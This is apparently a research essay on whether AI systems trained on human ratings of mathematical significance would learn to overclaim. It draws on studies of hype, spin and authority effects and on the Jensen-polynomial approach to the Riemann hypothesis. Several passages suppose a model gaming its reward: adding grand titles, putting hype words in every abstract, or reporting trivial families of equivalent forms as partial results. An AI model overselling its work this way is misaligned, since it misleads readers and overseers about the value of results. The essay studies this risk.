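New connections can matter as much as new concepts. *What is good mathematics?*, an earlier essay by Tao (2007), traces the history of Szemerédi's theorem, the result that any set of whole numbers with positive density contains evenly spaced runs of every length. Hillel Furstenberg saw an analogy between this problem and ergodic theory, the study of how systems evolve over time. He turned the analogy into a precise equivalence and found a new proof, and he and others went on to prove many further theorems. In 2007, many of those still had no known elementary proof.

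The same essay lists 21 kinds of good mathematics, including notation that unifies earlier results, clear exposition, and good public relations, which means showcasing an achievement effectively to people outside the field. Tao sees no obvious way to rank work across all these qualities, and notes that most of them apart from rigour are partly subjective. But he also describes a field that goes wrong by generalising results for its own sake.

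Some of these writers were defending their own work. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without mentioning that it answered criticism of him, and Bessis is arguing for the value of his own definitions. Hardy would not have accepted the whole view either. He thought that the quality of a lecturer's drawings did not affect the truth of the theorems, and Bessis quotes him dismissing exposition as "work for second-rate minds". The case is stronger for definitions and connections, which other mathematicians can use in proofs, than for attractive prose.

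### What a penalty on presentation would cost

If a good name or definition adds significance, the formula needs another term:

$$r = c\,(s_0 + e + b).$$

Here $s_0$ is the significance of the bare theorem, $e$ is what its concepts, connections and level of generality really add, and $b$ is credit with nothing behind it. The true significance is now $s_0 + e$. Suppose a system writes up one theorem, with $s_0 = 1$, in three ways:

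| Draft | True significance | Readers' rating | Rating if the scorer ignores presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With a useful definition ($e = 2$) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| With a grand title ($b = 2$) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Readers can't tell the useful definition from the grand title, so a system trained on their ratings will learn to write whichever takes less effort. A scorer that ignores presentation removes the reward for both. A scorer that penalized every departure from the plain draft would be even worse, because it would rank the best of the three drafts below the plain one.

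Mathematicians have worked under a rule much like the scorer that ignores presentation. Bessis calls it their "honor code", under which definitions earn no points and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He grants that the code helped keep the field meritocratic. It worked because the person who proved a big theorem had usually invented the concepts that made the proof possible, so the theorem was evidence of the concepts. Bessis argues that AI breaks this link because it can solve problems without developing new concepts. Grand titles could not raise a reward based only on theorems, but such a reward would give a model little reason to do the kind of work that Bessis, Scholze and Thurston valued most.

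The table also affects how to interpret experiments. If readers rate a theorem higher after its presentation changes, they weren't necessarily fooled, because the new presentation may be better. A test for overclaiming has to change something that adds no content, such as words of praise.

Poincaré's account suggests how to tell $e$ from $b$. After a good choice of name, proofs about one object carry over to others. The word "group" does this, but the "parity rigidity principle" shortens no proofs except perhaps those that algebra students can already write in a line or two. Such evidence can take years to appear. Tao (2007) remarks that many qualities of good mathematics are hard to measure except in hindsight. His 2026 essay describes the slow process by which mathematicians find a result's natural generality and its place in textbooks, and calls it the stage least open to optimisation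 by AI tools. But training has to score a draft soon after the model writes it, when a good definition may look much like a merely impressive one.

So this view doesn't make overclaiming less likely. It rules out the simplest remedy, and it means that some presentation effects are deserved.

### People and companies with something to sell

A company has reason to exaggerate what its product can do, because it wants customers and investors. It would have that reason even if its models never overstated their mathematical results. On this argument, the exaggerated claims about AI and mathematics so far are ordinary advertising and are not evidence that training on ratings makes a model overclaim.

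Mathematicians have supplied most of the premises. Tao (2026) writes that much of the public evidence about AI's abilities in mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias, because developers announce successes and not failures. They also frequently leave out how many attempts the system made and how much human help and computing it used. An announcement that omits this information can describe the theorem accurately and still make the achievement look bigger than it was.

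Bessis tried to work out why start-ups in AI for mathematics were raising so much money. One strategy he considered as an explanation was to build something striking but useless, give the impression of having solved a major scientific problem, and hope that a large company buys the start-up. He also thinks that the promise of "solving mathematics" is irresistible to investors who remember what AI did to chess and Go. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's claim that hundreds of mathematicians will earn Fields Medals with its model, and calls the claim absurd.

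The public can exaggerate the significance of a model's mathematical results even when the model doesn't. In February 2026, the First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, released ten "research-level" questions to test AI systems. Bessis considered them closer to technical lemmas than to serious papers. He feared that a perfect score would lead to headlines about AI defeating the world's top mathematicians, because journalists and readers might not know what a lemma is.

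Anyone who already expects companies to exaggerate learns little about models from an exaggerated announcement. Suppose a company would exaggerate 80 percent of its announcements if its model were neutral and 90 percent if the model had learned to overclaim. If the two cases start out equally likely, one exaggerated announcement raises the probability that the model has learned to overclaim from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

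If people are responsible for overclaiming, disclosure and independent testing should help more than changes to training. In First Proof's second round, experts refereed solutions from four AI systems to ten problems whose answers had never appeared online. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The published results also include the three problems on which no system met that standard, which a company's own announcement might have left out.

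None of these writers concludes that training is harmless, and Tao gives a reason to think it isn't. He expects AI tools to weaken the link between measures of mathematical success and what they are meant to measure, partly because of the industry's financial incentives and partly because generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory. These causes can reinforce each other, since a company that rewards its model for results that make good headlines is training it to serve the company's own incentives.

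The lack of clear cases so far is also weak evidence about what would happen if developers trained models heavily on ratings of mathematical significance. Developers have published little about such training. Tong and colleagues did something fairly close when they trained a system on citations, but that system proposes research ideas and doesn't write up theorems.

As models draft more of the text and people edit it, it will become harder to tell who is responsible for overclaims. A developer could find out by comparing the same model's unedited write-ups of one theorem from before and after training on ratings. If the later write-ups overclaim more, the training contributed. If only the published versions overclaim, the editors are responsible.

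### Where the views part

These disagreements leave five questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Do readers' ratings move when only the presentation changes? If expert readers discount packaging, empty praise should have little effect on specialists with time to read, whatever it does to outsiders.
- Can a reader tell an unearned claim from an earned one when the rating is due? Even those who count presentation as part of the mathematics need some way to separate a useful name from a merely suggestive one, and a real connection from a decorative one.
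- Do models trained on ratings exploit the gap between looking good and being good? Assistant models are the natural place to look, since developers have already trained them on people's preferences.
- Has it happened in mathematics? An exaggerated announcement isn't enough to show this, because the exaggeration has to come from the model and not from its owner.
- Can a scoring method avoid the problem? It would have to give nothing for a grand title and still reward a definition like the ones Bessis needed for his theorem.

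## Whether promotional language and reputation raise readers' ratings

A system trained on readers' ratings can gain from overselling its theorems only if presentation alone affects those ratings. Most research on how scientists promote their work comes from medicine, and much of it counts promotional words or compares the counts with later success. To find out whether the wording affects ratings, researchers have to change how a piece of work is presented while keeping its content the same. A few have done this, and in two of the studies the readers were mathematicians.

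### The growth of hype in biomedicine

Biomedical scientists praise their own work more than they did in the 1980s. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, studied the abstracts of 901,717 successful grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Of the 139 adjectives they classed as hype, 130 became more common between 1985 and 2020. The share of abstracts with at least one of these adjectives rose from 72 to 97 percent.

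Software tagged every adjective, and a statistical test picked out the 1,888 whose frequency differed between 1985 and 2020. A linguist and a biomedical researcher then discarded technical terms and read the remaining adjectives in context, often in hundreds of sentences each. They counted a use as promotional if they could delete the adjective, or swap in a neutral word, without changing the information. An adjective went on the list of promotional words if more than 30 percent of the uses they read were promotional. The two worked separately and mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

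The method can put a word on the list even if most of its uses aren't promotional, and it leaves out any promotional adjective that was as common in 1985 as in 2020.

The 130 adjectives rose by an average of 1,378 percent, but words that started from almost nothing pull that average up. "Sustainable", for example, appeared once in 1985 and rose by 25,157 percent. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted about 6,000 promotional words per million in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020, so their frequency roughly doubled. Some words of praise, such as "important" and "major", became less common.

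Journal abstracts show the same trend. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) searched 2,394,480 journal abstracts of NIH-funded research for the same 139 adjectives and found that 133 had become more common. "Novel" was about nine times as frequent in 2020 as in 1985.

Competition for money and attention could explain this, but scientists may also be copying their funder. In a companion paper, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, the same team found 138 of the 139 words in the NIH's own calls for applications. For 55 of them, the trend in the calls matched the trend in the applications. In one call from 2020, the NIH asked for research that was "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative". An applicant who reads that has an obvious reason to write "transformative", whether or not the word impresses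 reviewers.

The growth of hype in NIH applications is weak evidence that hype helps win funding. The NIH archive contains only successful applications, so Millar and colleagues could not check whether the rejected ones used less hype.

Counting hype in mathematics will require a different word list. This one includes "fundamental", "critical", "effective", "strong" and "ideal", which all have technical meanings in mathematics. A critical point of a function, for instance, is one where its slope is zero. A program that counted these words could wrongly classify a plainly written paper on effective bounds as promotional.

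### Hype and success

Grant applications with more promotional language are funded slightly more often. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words appeared in funded and rejected applications. They studied 9,096 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research, and 2,439 that Northwestern University researchers had sent to the NIH. At the foundation, promotional words made up 1.02 percent of the text in funded applications and 0.98 percent in rejected ones, a difference of roughly one word in an application of average length (about 2,800 words).

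After adjusting for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, gender and other factors, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 47 percent higher odds of funding at the foundation and 51 percent higher odds at the NIH. But an extra percentage point would double the share of promotional words in a typical application. A more ordinary difference of one standard deviation, or 0.4 points, corresponds to about 17 percent higher odds at the foundation. For an applicant with the average 17.4 percent chance of funding, that would mean a chance of about 19.7 percent.

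Published papers show a similar pattern. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, examined 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Each extra percentage point of promotional words, or about two words in an abstract of average length, was associated with 14 percent more citations a year. Adjusting for the journal, year, field, number of authors and other features reduced this to 9 percent. For a paper that gets 15 citations a year for 16 years, 14 percent is about 34 extra citations, and 9 percent is about 22. The three journals publish some mathematics, but the analysis groups it with the natural sciences and so gives no separate figure for mathematicians.

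The link between promotional language and citations weakened over the three decades covered by the abstracts. The estimated ratio shrinks by about 0.4 percent a year, or roughly 11 percent over thirty years, which is about as large as the average association. The link with mentions on social media and elsewhere online has grown stronger. Stavrova and colleagues speculate that researchers have become more sceptical of hype and the public has not. If so, that would support the view that experts discount promotional language, at least when they decide what to cite.

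These correlations could arise even if the words had no effect, because authors may use stronger words to describe better work. Suppose that half of all papers are strong and get 20 citations a year, that the other half get 10, and that readers ignore the wording. If authors use "unprecedented" in 30 percent of strong papers and 10 percent of weak ones, papers with the word will average 17.5 citations a year and papers without it about 14.4, a 22 percent difference that the word did not cause.

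Peng and colleagues found some evidence that hype does track the content. They scored 11,550 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation for innovativeness by looking at which journals each one cited together, on the theory that unusual pairings reflect unusual combinations of ideas. Each extra percentage point of promotional words went with a score 1.4 points higher, where the median was about 8. But the innovativeness score did not predict funding, so this kind of novelty is unlikely to explain why applications with more hype did better. Some other merit might, such as a more important problem or a more convincing plan. (The two grant studies come from the same team and seem to share much of their data, so they do not confirm each other independently.)

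Whether hype causes success matters less for training an AI system than for a scientist deciding how to write an abstract. In the example with "unprecedented", a reward model fitted to citations would score abstracts containing the word higher, because the word predicts citations in papers written by people. A system trained against that reward model could then put the word in every abstract, including those of weak papers, and get a higher reward even if the word had no effect on human readers. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations could have learned a correlation of this kind.

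### Experiments that change the text

Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words in grant applications with neutral synonyms, changing "revolutionary innovation" to "different innovation", for example. They then used a language model to score how positive the text sounded before and after. The model had been trained on about a thousand sentences that three people had labelled as positive, neutral or negative. With every promotional word replaced, about 92 percent of the NIH applications scored as less positive, as did 88 percent of those to the National Science Foundation, another US government funder. The experiment shows that promotional words make applications sound more positive, but no human readers took part, so it doesn't show that removing the words would have changed any reviewer's mind.

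Eriksson (2012), who had moved from pure mathematics into social science, suspected that people there were too much in awe of equations. For *The nonsense math effect*, he recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through an online job site and paid them 50 cents each to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects a person's chances of getting a job.

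Each participant saw one of the two abstracts with an extra sentence at the end that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects, and the symbols in the equation didn't correspond to anything in the research.

On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without. The difference depended on what they had studied:

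| Area of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

(The intervals follow from the averages and standard deviations that Eriksson reports.)

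His paper is inconsistent about medicine. The abstract lists it among the fields with no effect, but the discussion names only mathematics, science and technology. With 16 medical graduates, the data are compatible with no effect or one as large as in the humanities. The result for mathematics, science and technology is firmer because its interval excludes a gain of 6.6 points, but a gain of 2 or 3 points is still possible.

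Experience of reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson thinks the effect depended on readers' ability to judge the added material, though he did not test this directly. He cites a similar pattern in a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, where irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

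In the Language Log post *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, the linguist Mark Liberman concluded only that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress readers who don't understand it. One commenter defended the participants, arguing that abstracts often promise more than they explain, and that a reader may reasonably assume the paper delivers the model and referees have checked it. On this reading, the participants gave credit for work they had been led to believe existed.

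This is only partly reassuring about mathematicians. Eriksson doesn't say how many of the 69 were mathematicians rather than, say, engineers. The trick also used equations, which mathematicians know best. A fairer test for a number theorist might be an impressive but irrelevant sentence about quantum field theory. If Eriksson's explanation is right, such a sentence could raise mathematicians' ratings for the same reason that the equation raised the ratings of people with humanities degrees.

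Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised trial of "spin", which in medical publishing means reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, they took published abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusions presented the treatment favourably. They rewrote the abstracts without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all cancer specialists judging research in their own field, to read one version or the other. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, some of the clinicians had run trials or written them up.

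On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial than those who read one without spin (95 percent interval, 0.07 to 1.35). They were also 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article, but they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. The difference in their ratings of the study's importance was not statistically significant.

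Of these ratings, importance is the closest to the significance of a theorem, so the lack of a detected effect on it counts somewhat against the prediction. The trial may have been too small to detect one, since even the effect on perceived benefit was barely distinguishable from chance. Spin also increased interest in reading the full article, so readers who choose papers by their abstracts would give the spun ones more attention.

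Spin also differs from hype in that it misleads readers about what a trial found, whereas an abstract can call a theorem "fundamental" and still state it exactly. This may be why Millar and colleagues, who knew of the trial, still wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet shown that hype in research reports affects how readers evaluate them. Research on spin has mostly been about how often it occurs. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a 2017 review, covered 35 reports, only two of which examined how spin affects readers.

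### A famous name on a mathematical argument

Who wrote an argument affects how persuasive mathematicians find it, at least when it falls short of a proof. In *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) tested the effect of an author's name on 190 research mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 undergraduates.

Everyone read three arguments and rated how persuasive each was, from 0 to 100 percent. One was an informal argument by Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, about the digits of π. Another was a picture that J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated twentieth-century analyst, used to argue for a fixed-point theorem, which says that a certain kind of function must map some point to itself. The third was a proof by induction, from a textbook, about the size of the $n$th prime. For each argument, only a random half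 of the readers saw where it came from.

Gowers's name raised the average rating of his argument by 8 points across both groups, and the effect held when the mathematicians were considered separately. Littlewood's name raised the mathematicians' rating of his picture by 17 points but had no detectable effect on the ratings of the students, many of whom had learned that a picture is never a proof. Naming the textbook made no difference to ratings of the induction proof, which both groups found highly persuasive anyway.

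Inglis and Mejia-Ramos repeated the experiment with 71 mathematicians in the United States, in case the textbook had too little prestige or the induction proof was too easy to show an effect. They replaced that proof with a harder one by George Pólya, whose name most mathematicians know. Naming the author again raised ratings of the two informal arguments, but not of Pólya's proof.

A famous name might also have changed how people understood the question. Someone reading an anonymous argument might ask whether a journal would accept it, while someone reading one under Gowers's name might ask whether he was probably right. In a third experiment, 214 mathematicians rated how persuaded they were that the claim was true, given only the information in the argument. Both effects remained, although Littlewood's shrank. The difference for the induction proof fell just short of statistical significance.

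Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain the results by suggesting that a name affects the rating only if the reader is still unsure after reading the argument. An informal argument leaves much more doubt than a clear proof. They predict that names would also matter for a proof that is too hard to follow, or that the reader doesn't want to spend effort on, but they did not test this.

An unknown author can lower readers' ratings. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, interviewed nine mathematicians about six arguments attributed either to other mathematicians or to undergraduates. Most accepted an argument when they thought a colleague had written it and were more critical of the same argument from a student. The sample is small, and a teacher has good reason to hold a student to a different standard, such as whether the student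 has shown what the course was meant to teach.

Trusting a famous author isn't necessarily a mistake either. One mathematician in the first experiment commented that a reputable author would disclose any convincing evidence he knew of against his claim. For that reader, the author's name was evidence about the mathematics, so part of the increase in the rating was deserved.

Neither study presented an argument as the work of an AI system. Readers might treat an AI author like an undergraduate and judge its work more harshly, or they might be impressed by the name of the laboratory that built it. A system usually cannot choose whose name goes on its paper, but it can mention respected mathematicians in the text, for instance by saying which of them first asked the question.

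### Persuasion and significance

Both of these studies were about whether an argument is convincing, not how much the result matters. Someone who has followed a proof may have no doubt that the theorem is true and still be quite unsure whether anyone will use it in ten years. If names and other cues act on whatever doubt remains, as the explanation by uncertainty suggests, they should affect ratings of significance even for results with a complete proof.

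An expert in the theorem's own field starts with less doubt about its significance, because they know which problems people have been stuck on and can compare the theorem with earlier ones. So the effect should be smallest for specialists with time to read, and larger for a rater from another field who can follow the statement but can't judge how it relates to earlier work. This is an extrapolation from an experiment on persuasion, and a direct test could prove it wrong.

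The experiments may also underestimate how much a trained system could raise readers' ratings, because each tried only one change per text. Eriksson wrote one nonsense sentence, and Boutron and colleagues compared two versions of each abstract. A system in training tries many phrasings and keeps those that score well, so it can raise its ratings even if the average phrasing has no effect.

Suppose that different ways of writing up the same theorem change experts' ratings by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points on a 100-point scale. An experimenter who tested one wording chosen at random would probably report no effect. But if readers largely agree about which wordings they prefer, the best of 16 wordings would gain about 5 points on average, and the best of 1,000 nearly 10, by the same calculation as for the sixteen drafts.

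## Links to famous open problems that prove little

An unearned link to a famous open problem may also sway readers who are unsure how much a theorem matters. It is hard to notice that the link is unearned when the stated connection is real.

The easiest way to link a result to a famous open problem is to restate the problem. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is equivalent to the statement that every whole number from 2 upwards is the average of two primes (which may be the same prime). A proof of either version would immediately prove the other, so neither is easier.

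A restatement made of infinitely many cases leaves more room for overclaiming, because a writer can prove some of the cases. Let $C$ be any unproved conjecture, and for each whole number $n$ let $C(n)$ be the statement "$C$ is true, or $n$ is not a power of 10". Then $C$ is true exactly when every $C(n)$ is true. $C(n)$ is automatically true unless $n$ is 1, 10, 100 and so on. A one-line proof therefore covers 100 percent of the cases, in the sense that the share of exceptions among the first $N$ numbers shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. The proof gives no information about $C$, because each exception is equivalent to $C$ itself.

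The trick is obvious here, but in real mathematics even the easier cases can take hard, original work, so it is less clear where the difficulty lies.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Jensen polynomials

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots,$$

where $s$ is a complex number such as $3 + 4i$, with real part 3 and imaginary part 4. (The sum works only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values.) The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and mathematicians call those zeros trivial. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2, which puts all of them on one vertical line, the critical line. If so, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) explains, mathematicians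 can estimate very accurately how many primes lie in any given range.

The Riemann Hypothesis was open for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work described next appeared before the proof, when the hypothesis was still the most famous open problem in mathematics.

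In 1927 George Pólya, building on notes by Jensen, proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement with infinitely many cases. Multiplying the zeta function by some standard factors gives a function that is symmetric about the critical line and has the same nontrivial zeros. The coefficients of its power series around $s = 1/2$, suitably scaled, form a sequence of real numbers $\gamma(0), \gamma(1), \gamma(2), \ldots$ For each degree $d$ and each shift $n$, the Jensen polynomial is

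$$J^{d,n}(X) = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{d}{j}\, \gamma(n+j)\, X^j.$$

The hypothesis is true exactly when all of these polynomials have only real zeros. In degree 2, for example, the polynomial is $\gamma(n) + 2\gamma(n+1)X + \gamma(n+2)X^2$, and the quadratic formula shows that its zeros are real exactly when $\gamma(n+1)^2 \geq \gamma(n)\gamma(n+2)$.

The polynomials form a grid, with a row for each degree and a column for each shift. Showing that every polynomial in the shift 0 column has only real zeros would prove the hypothesis, because all the other polynomials would then have only real zeros too.

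Griffin, Ono and colleagues (2019), in *Jensen polynomials for the Riemann zeta function and other sequences*, proved that for every degree, all the polynomials from some shift onwards have only real zeros. For degrees 1 to 8 they proved it for every shift, while earlier work had reached degree 3. They showed that as the shift $n$ grows, the polynomial of degree $d$, suitably moved and stretched, approaches the Hermite polynomial of degree $d$, which has $d$ different real zeros. In degree 3 this is $X^3 - 6X$. A small enough change in the coefficients can't make these zeros meet, and two of them would have to meet before leaving the real line, because non-real zeros of a real polynomial come in pairs.

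The abstract accurately describes this as real zeros for "a density 1 subset of the Jensen polynomials of each degree", which means 100 percent of each row in the same sense as in the example with powers of 10. But each row can still have finitely many exceptions, and one of them could be at shift 0. The full results for degrees 1 to 8 added nothing at shift 0 either, because another mathematician, Chasse, had already confirmed real zeros there for every degree up to $2 \cdot 10^{17}$, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

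The paper's introduction does not claim that the theorems bring a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis closer. Still, the idea that they were evidence for the hypothesis was common enough that Farmer (2020) wrote *Jensen polynomials are not a viable route to proving the Riemann Hypothesis* to argue against that idea.

### What differentiation loses

Farmer's objection starts from the fact that dropping the first $n$ coefficients of a power series, in the form that Jensen used, amounts to differentiating the function $n$ times. If a function of the relevant kind has only real zeros, so do all its derivatives, but a derivative can have only real zeros even when the original function does not. For example, $x^3 - 3x + 1$ has three real zeros, while $x^3 - 3x + 5$ has one real zero and two non-real ones. Both have the derivative $3x^2 - 3$, whose zeros are 1 and −1, so the derivative alone is not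 enough to determine whether the original function has only real zeros.

The same thing happens with a large class of functions that includes the rescaled zeta function. Farmer cites a theorem by Kim that if all the zeros of such a function lie in a strip around the real line, then in any bounded region they all become real after enough differentiations. Ki proved that the derivatives of the rescaled zeta function approach a cosine wave, whose zeros are all real and evenly spaced. A similar result holds for a family of functions that share zeta's symmetry, many of which violate their own version of the Riemann hypothesis. So we should expect real zeros at large shifts whether or not the hypothesis is true.

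Farmer built a function to show this. He took $\cos(z)$, all of whose zeros are real, and moved the four zeros nearest to 10 and −10 off the real line, to $\pm 10 \pm i$:

$$X_{10}(z) = \cos(z)\, \frac{\big(z^2 - (10+i)^2\big)\big(z^2 - (10-i)^2\big)}{\big(z^2 - (5\pi/2)^2\big)\big(z^2 - (7\pi/2)^2\big)}.$$

The analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for this function is that all its zeros are real, and it fails almost at once, since only two positive zeros come before the misplaced ones. Yet every zero of the first derivative is real, and so every classical Jensen polynomial with a shift of 1 or more has only real zeros. Griffin and colleagues use a slightly different version of the polynomials, built from even powers, so Farmer tried that too. For shift 50,000 and degree 6, after moving and stretching, he found

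$$x^6 - 30.0058x^4 - 0.894x^3 + 180.045x^2 + 5.368x - 120,$$

while the Hermite polynomial is $x^6 - 30x^4 + 180x^2 - 120$. The Hermite pattern shows up even in a function built to break the hypothesis.

At shift 0, the classical Jensen polynomials must eventually have non-real zeros, but for $X_{10}$ this happens only after degree 118. A Taylor polynomial, which cuts off the power series at some degree, already reveals the problem at degree 20. Farmer repeated the comparison with the misplaced zeros further out.

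| Position of the misplaced zeros | Jensen polynomials have only real zeros up to degree | Taylor polynomials reveal a non-real zero from degree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 118 | 20 |
| 20 | 749 | 60 |
| 40 | 1,897 | 118 |
| 60 | 4,242 | 175 |

The Jensen polynomials need about 6 times the degree in the first row and 24 times in the last. Chasse proved that if all the zeta function's zeros up to height $T$ (the size of the imaginary part) are on the critical line, then the Jensen polynomials at shift 0 have only real zeros for every degree below $T^2$. So checking the zeros up to a height of about 450 million is enough to reach the degree of $2 \cdot 10^{17}$.

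Many more equivalent forms of the Riemann hypothesis are easy to produce. Farmer describes work by O'Sullivan, who replaced the powers of $X$ in the Jensen polynomials with Hermite polynomials and got another family whose zeros are all real exactly when the hypothesis is true. Whenever a Jensen polynomial has only real zeros, so does the corresponding polynomial in O'Sullivan's family, so his family is even worse at detecting a violation. An AI system rewarded for connections to the hypothesis could generate such families, prove the easy part of each, and report every one as a partial result on an equivalent form.

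Farmer rejects a second connection in the 2019 abstract, to the conjecture of Dyson, Montgomery and Odlyzko that the zeta function's zeros are spaced like the eigenvalues of large random matrices. The abstract describes the Hermite limit as proving this prediction "in derivative aspect". A specialist knows that this phrase restricts the result to what happens after more and more differentiation, but an outsider may miss the restriction. Farmer points out that differentiation leads to the same evenly spaced limit even for random functions whose zeros start out with quite different statistics, so reaching the limit is little evidence of how the original zeros were spaced.

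### What the theorem achieves without the hypothesis

Griffin and colleagues proved a general theorem about sequences of numbers, and the zeta function is only one application. Another concerns partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers when order doesn't matter. There are five partitions of 4, for example, so $p(4) = 5$. If $p(n)$ takes the place of $\gamma(n)$, the Jensen polynomial of degree 2 has real zeros exactly when

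$$p(n+1)^2 \geq p(n)\,p(n+2).$$

This narrowly fails at $n = 24$, because $1958^2 = 3{,}833{,}764$ is less than $1575 \times 2436 = 3{,}836{,}700$, but it holds from $n = 25$ on. In degree 3, the zeros are real from $n = 94$ on. Chen, Jia and Wang conjectured that in every degree the zeros are real from some $n$ on, and Griffin and colleagues proved it.

"From some shift onwards" is the natural answer for partitions, since the property fails for small $n$. The same phrase leaves out the column that would settle the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematics is equally good in both applications, but it resolves only the partition problem.

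The paper also gives a formula for the coefficients $\gamma(n)$, and even a short version of it is accurate to within about 0.001 percent at $n = 100$. Farmer himself calls the appearance of Hermite polynomials interesting and surprising. He thinks it may be a case of a new universal law, and he shows that it carries more information than Ki's theorem. A reader can rate the work highly for these reasons without crediting it with progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

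### A strip with no zeros

OpenAI's October 2026 claim about the zeta function is much more closely connected to the Riemann hypothesis. One of the 722 AI-written manuscripts the company released that month contains an argument that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so this would confine them to the strip between 1/8 and 7/8. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports that a second manuscript uses another method to reach the weaker bound of 11/12.

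The boundary was new because it did not depend on height. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a margin along the edge of the strip between 0 and 1, and that margin narrowed with height. In The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs*, the Rutgers number theorist Alex Kontorovich recalls thinking that even slightly widening this margin would be a massive breakthrough.

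To see what such a boundary does for primes, let $\psi(x)$ be a weighted count of the primes up to $x$, in which each prime $p$ counts as $\log p$, and so does each power of $p$ up to $x$. An exact formula connects it to the zeros:

$$\psi(x) = x - \sum_{\rho} \frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho} + \text{small terms},$$

where $\rho$ runs over the nontrivial zeros. The main estimate is $x$, and each zero contributes an error. If $\rho$ has real part $\beta$, then $x^\rho$ has size $x^\beta$, so zeros further to the right can do more damage. If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, the total error is at most a constant times $x^\theta (\log x)^2$. The ordinary count of primes then has an error of at most a constant times $x^\theta \log x$ when compared with the standard estimate, the integral of $1/\log t$ from 2 to $x$.

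The older, thinning margins did not allow any $\theta$ below 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $\theta = 7/8$ guarantees that the estimate for an 800-digit $x$ is right in roughly its first 100 digits. The Riemann hypothesis would give $\theta = 1/2$ and increase that to roughly the first 400.

The bound is not useful for small numbers. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only about 38,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). But a trillion to the power 7/8 is about 32 billion, so the bound permits an error nearly as large as the count. The strip matters because the bound holds for all numbers, however large.

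*A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, reports that Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to OpenAI's work, believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, and that he and others were still reviewing it. As of 29 October, kwnorton had found no completed peer review of both manuscripts. Some readers treated the matter as settled anyway. On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the critical line, which is the same claim as the 7/8 result.

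Alpöge's proof has since settled the statement by showing that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, so none has a real part above 7/8. The Lean and Mathlib communities compared his theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. This doesn't confirm OpenAI's manuscripts, because a wrong argument can have a true conclusion, as when a chatbot turned a faulty factorisation into a correct Lean proof.

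### Tests for an earned link

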